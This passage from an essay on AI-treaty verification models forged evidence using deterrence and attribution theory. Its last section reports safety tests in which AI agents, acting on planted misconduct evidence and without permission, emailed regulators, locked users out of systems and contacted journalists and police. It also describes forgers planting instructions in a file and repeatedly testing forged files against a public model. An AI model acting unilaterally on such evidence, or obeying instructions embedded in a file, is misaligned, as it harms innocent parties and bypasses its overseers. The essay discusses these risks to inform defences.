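*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal that may point to the right attacker, the wrong one or nobody, and decides whom to punish. It benefits from punishing the guilty party and is worse off if it punishes an innocent one. Everyone behaves rationally and knows how reliable the signals are. The paper does not apply the model to AI, but we can do so by treating developers as the potential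 attackers and the verifier as the defender.

The model allows for three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the defender sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but this was a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US Defense Department computers. The department blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

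Forgery can produce a false alarm if nobody broke the rules, or a misidentification if someone other than D did. For example, a fake log of a run that never happened causes a false alarm. Planting D's name on another company's secret run causes a misidentification and lets that company escape.

The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. If everyone expects company E to cheat, the verifier will suspect E whenever an alarm sounds, so D risks less by cheating too. MIT News quotes Wolitzky's example that a habit of blaming Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. A verifier that automatically suspects one developer is unfair to that developer and makes cheating safer for the rest.

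### When better detection makes matters worse

Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks without getting worse at telling who was responsible. Cutting f would reduce false alarms, so the theory supports spending money on making evidence harder to forge.

Other improvements can backfire. In one of their examples, Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75% sure that the suspect attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and one type of signal can come only from a Saudi attack. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%.

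Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. This makes Iran less sure about Israel as well. Eventually Iran never punishes anyone, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack at every opportunity.

A conclusive test can also do harm by encouraging attacks. Their other example has a single potential attacker. An attack triggers an ordinary alarm 75% of the time, and the alarm also sounds in 25% of cases without an attack. The defender punishes only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the attacker strikes in 25% of its opportunities. The defender then discovers a piece of code that appears only in this attacker's work and that the defender can find in a quarter of attacks. When an alarm sounds and the defender doesn't find the code, it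 now has more reason to think the alarm is false. The attacker knows this and strikes in 33% of its opportunities.

Something similar could happen if a verifier could use signed training records to identify some secret runs with certainty. Its staff might start to dismiss ordinary power alarms that came without such a record, and developers could exploit this. The verifier can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand how it will respond to an ordinary alarm and keeping to that decision.

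The paper also models whom an attacker would imitate to hide its own attacks. Other things being equal, the attacker prefers someone who is aggressive and easy to detect, identify and mimic. The attacker in this model wants to escape punishment and gains nothing directly from harming the party it imitates, so extending the result to deliberate framing is an inference. That inference suggests that a developer with a poor safety record and a distinctive watermark would be a tempting target.

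A bad reputation may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose D's record raises the starting probability of guilt from 1% to 5%, but also raises f from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. After the meter's signal, the probability of guilt is 32%, almost the same as for a developer with a good reputation.

### Public pressure to blame someone

A victim may know who attacked it and still keep quiet. Syria did not publicly blame Israel immediately after an Israeli strike destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show that tolerating an attack can be rational when the victim has no effective response.

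Their "blame game" has an attacker and a victim. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable, meaning that public blame would hurt it. The victim may or may not know which. A victim that doesn't know should blame the attacker if the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds:

> v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here C is the loss from blaming an attacker who isn't vulnerable, n is the loss from doing nothing, and g is the gain from blaming an attacker who is vulnerable. If C is 10, n is 2 and g is 6, the victim should be at least 50% confident that the attacker is vulnerable before blaming them. If public anger raises n to 6, 25% confidence is enough.

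An accuser can therefore weaken the case for caution without improving the evidence, by making inaction more embarrassing. This is an inference, because v* concerns the attacker's vulnerability, not its guilt, and the model excludes victims that knowingly blame an innocent party. But a regulator who receives a file on D and reads about it in a newspaper the next morning would face this pressure.

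Edwards and colleagues also find that a third party or an accident can break the peace between two others. If B is attacked and believes A was responsible, B may blame A, and A may then retaliate. A catalytic war could start this way. They suggest that better attribution on both sides would make peace more stable, while a large gap in ability could tempt the weaker side to strike first.

### From a private question to an irreversible act

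The verifier can choose a response between ignoring the signal and punishing D. Thompson and colleagues cite a rule from the law professor Richard Friedman that can help it choose. Under this rule, a court should convict only if the odds of guilt exceed the harm of a false conviction divided by the harm of a false acquittal. William Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies odds of at least 10 to 1. Thomas Starkie's version, with ninety-nine guilty people, implies at least 99 to 1.

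By the same rule, an action that would do little harm to an innocent D needs little evidence. The ladder below is similar to the escalation Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings. The percentages are illustrative, and a greater or more urgent danger would lower them.

| Response | Evidence needed | Rough probability of guilt | Cost to an innocent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | An allegation specific enough to test | 1% | Some staff time |
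| Inspection | One signal that passes basic checks and that D can't readily explain | 10% | Disruption and some risk to its secrets |
| Reversible restriction, such as a two-week pause in training | Signals that no single forger is likely to have made, or one strong signal of an urgent danger | 30% to 90% | Lost time and income |
| Irreversible action, such as destroying chips | Several independent signals, a full hearing for D, and no plausible account of a forgery | 99% | Possibly the company |

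The verifier should send **a private query** to the accuser as well as D. Before contacting D, it should secure the records that other companies hold, such as the electricity meter's data. It should also tell D to preserve its own logs. Keeping the query private limits the damage to an innocent D and reduces a forger's reward.

An inspection should produce new evidence that the accuser did not choose. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a "challenge inspection", which a country can demand at a particular site if it suspects illegal training there. This right is useful when the suspicion is sincere, but a rival could also use it to see inside D's data centre. The sealed computers that check records without revealing them would reduce the incentive to do so.

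**A reversible restriction** should stop the danger without doing all the harm the accuser wants. The verifier might stop training on the suspicious cluster but let D continue to serve its customers, and limit outgoing traffic so that nobody can remove the weights. The restriction should expire on a fixed date unless new evidence supports it. Otherwise an accuser could keep D restricted for months with repeated weak allegations.

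**Irreversible action** includes destroying chips, publishing D's secrets and attacking a data centre. The verifier should compare it with a continued pause, not with doing nothing. If a pause already prevents D from training the model, destroying the chips adds little safety and makes a mistake impossible to correct. The case for irreversible action is stronger if D is evading the pause or a hidden copy of the model could cause harm.

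Given the meter's figures, D's 31% would justify an inspection and perhaps a short pause. Even if forgery were impossible, the odds of 91 to 1 would fall just short of Starkie's standard. So no meter with an honest error rate of one in 10,000 could justify irreversible action unless the verifier already had other reasons to suspect D.

### Threatening enough without punishing too often

Adding a milder response can weaken deterrence, as Baliga and colleagues show for weapons. An uncertain defender may use a less destructive weapon where it would otherwise have used a stronger one. In their model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but the model leaves out some other dangers of such weapons.

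If a verifier imposed a small fine on every developer it suspected, a guilty developer might treat the fine as the price of a violation, and an innocent one would pay for something it had not done. Queries and inspections, by contrast, help the verifier decide whether a larger penalty is justified. The verifier can also announce in advance that it will impose the full penalty for any confirmed violation, even if its first response is mild.

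The paper finds that a defender that can commit to a policy deters more attacks. The best policy is harsher after some signals, but may be more lenient when the source of an attack is especially unclear. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three researchers advise the United States to retaliate aggressively when it knows who attacked and hold back when it doesn't. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds that a defender that can't always tell who attacked can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate.

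### Mismatches, malfunctions and malice

Most mismatches will probably have mundane causes. In Cankaya's system, a hash might fail to match because D evaded the rules, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. He warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the overconfident claims about Iraqi weapons as an example of the danger.

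Conversely, he warns that cheats will be harder to deter if they know they can pass off anomalies as malfunctions. A careful cheat could also keep its violations within the normal error rate. If D's honest records fail one check in a thousand, a verifier that ignores failures at that rate would also ignore equally rare real violations.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to find its typical false positives and their causes. The two sides would then agree on a procedure that increases disclosure in steps and must always end by attributing the mismatch to either technical error or malice. To account for framing, the procedure should also require investigators to determine who acted maliciously. If technical error and malice are the only verdicts available, an investigator who finds that somebody deliberately altered D's records might blame D for a saboteur's work.

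The procedure could also allow a third outcome, "unresolved", so that the verifier wouldn't have to claim more certainty than the evidence supports. This outcome would need consequences of its own, such as more frequent checks for six months. A guilty developer would try to make every case unresolvable if there were no consequences, and a forger would do the same if they were severe.

Little published work covers what such penalties should be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, explicitly leaves enforcement out.

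### The cost of waiting

If the accusation is true, the verifier takes a risk by holding off until it finds a second signal. In the meantime, D might finish training its model or copy the weights to another country, and no later penalty could undo that.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets deadlines in hours and days. Its Executive Council would rule on disputes between countries, and could require more monitoring, restrict AI activities or make a country give up hardware. The drafters hope that countries will wait for a ruling before taking what the treaty calls Protective Actions. If rulings took months, a frightened government might act alone on untested evidence.

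Short deadlines also help a forger, whose evidence has to withstand scrutiny for only two days. The International Atomic Energy Agency reportedly exposed the Niger letters within hours, but tracing a staged training run through bank records and login histories could take weeks. A sensible compromise would be to allow only temporary measures after a ruling made within hours, and to require a full investigation before permanent ones.

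By a rough calculation, a two-week pause on D's 10,000 chips would take up 3.36 million chip-hours, worth about $6.7 million at the earlier price of $2 each. With a 31% chance that D is guilty, Friedman's rule favours the pause if it would prevent more than about $15 million of harm in the case where D is guilty. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could easily cause more harm than that.

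If destroying the chips would cost an innocent D $300 million, the equivalent figure is about $660 million. This figure includes only harm that a pause would not prevent.

The calculation leaves out some important harms to D. Its customers might leave during the pause, and a rival's lead could become permanent. Promising to compensate developers whom the verifier wrongly restricts would make an early pause fairer, but it would not deter the rival, who benefits from D's lost time even if D is compensated.

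An accuser can also exploit the argument about high stakes by alleging a larger catastrophe. If any claim about the end of the world justified a pause, a poorly supported one could have more effect than a well-supported claim about a smaller danger. The verifier should therefore ask for evidence of the alleged danger as well as evidence of the training run.

### When an AI system receives the file

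The first reader of the file on D might be an AI agent that sorts a regulator's incoming reports, or one that works inside D and finds the memo on a server. In experiments, such agents have sometimes acted on this kind of evidence without asking anyone.

Anthropic described one case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests. Testers gave the model invented evidence that a drug company was falsifying clinical trial data, let it send e-mail, and encouraged it in its instructions to act boldly. The model wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration to report the fraud. In other tests with similar instructions, it locked users out of computer systems or sent messages to journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

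*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested several model families in staged misconduct scenarios and counted how often an agent reported the misconduct to outsiders, such as a regulator, without the user asking it to. The rates varied widely between families. Agents reported more often when their standing instructions encouraged them to act morally. They reported less often when their task was more complicated, or when they were given more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

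These experiments measured how willing the agents were to report misconduct, not how well they could recognise a forgery. The researchers had invented all the misconduct, so every model that contacted the authorities acted on false evidence. Many of the scenarios contained much stronger evidence than a single memo, so the results don't show that the models would accuse D on the strength of one. But somebody who wanted to frame D could build a scenario just as detailed.

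The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that people may deceive Claude to provoke a harmful intervention, and that such deception can be hard to spot. It accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission might be justified in principle, once Claude has tried other options. But it tells Claude to more or less rule this out for now, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust the model's judgement and mistakes could be serious.

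This policy would protect an innocent D from a hasty report, but it could also delay the discovery of a guilty one. Anthropic wants its models to follow the policy, but they don't always do so. The regulator can set its own limits by letting the agent read the file, record its hash and list the missing evidence, while leaving any contact with outsiders to a named official. The agent should treat everything in the file as evidence and never as instructions, since a forger could include an instruction to raise the alarm.

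A forger may also find it easier to practise on an AI system than on a human inspector. If the regulator uses a publicly available model, the forger can test versions of the file on it until one succeeds. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of accepting each version as genuine. After 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one has worked, and the regulator will see only that one. This makes f much larger than a single test of the model would suggest.

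Using a hundred copies of the same model to assess the memo would not solve the problem, because they are likely to share the same weaknesses. If all hundred rate the memo as convincing, the regulator should count that as one assessment and ask the electricity company for its meter readings.
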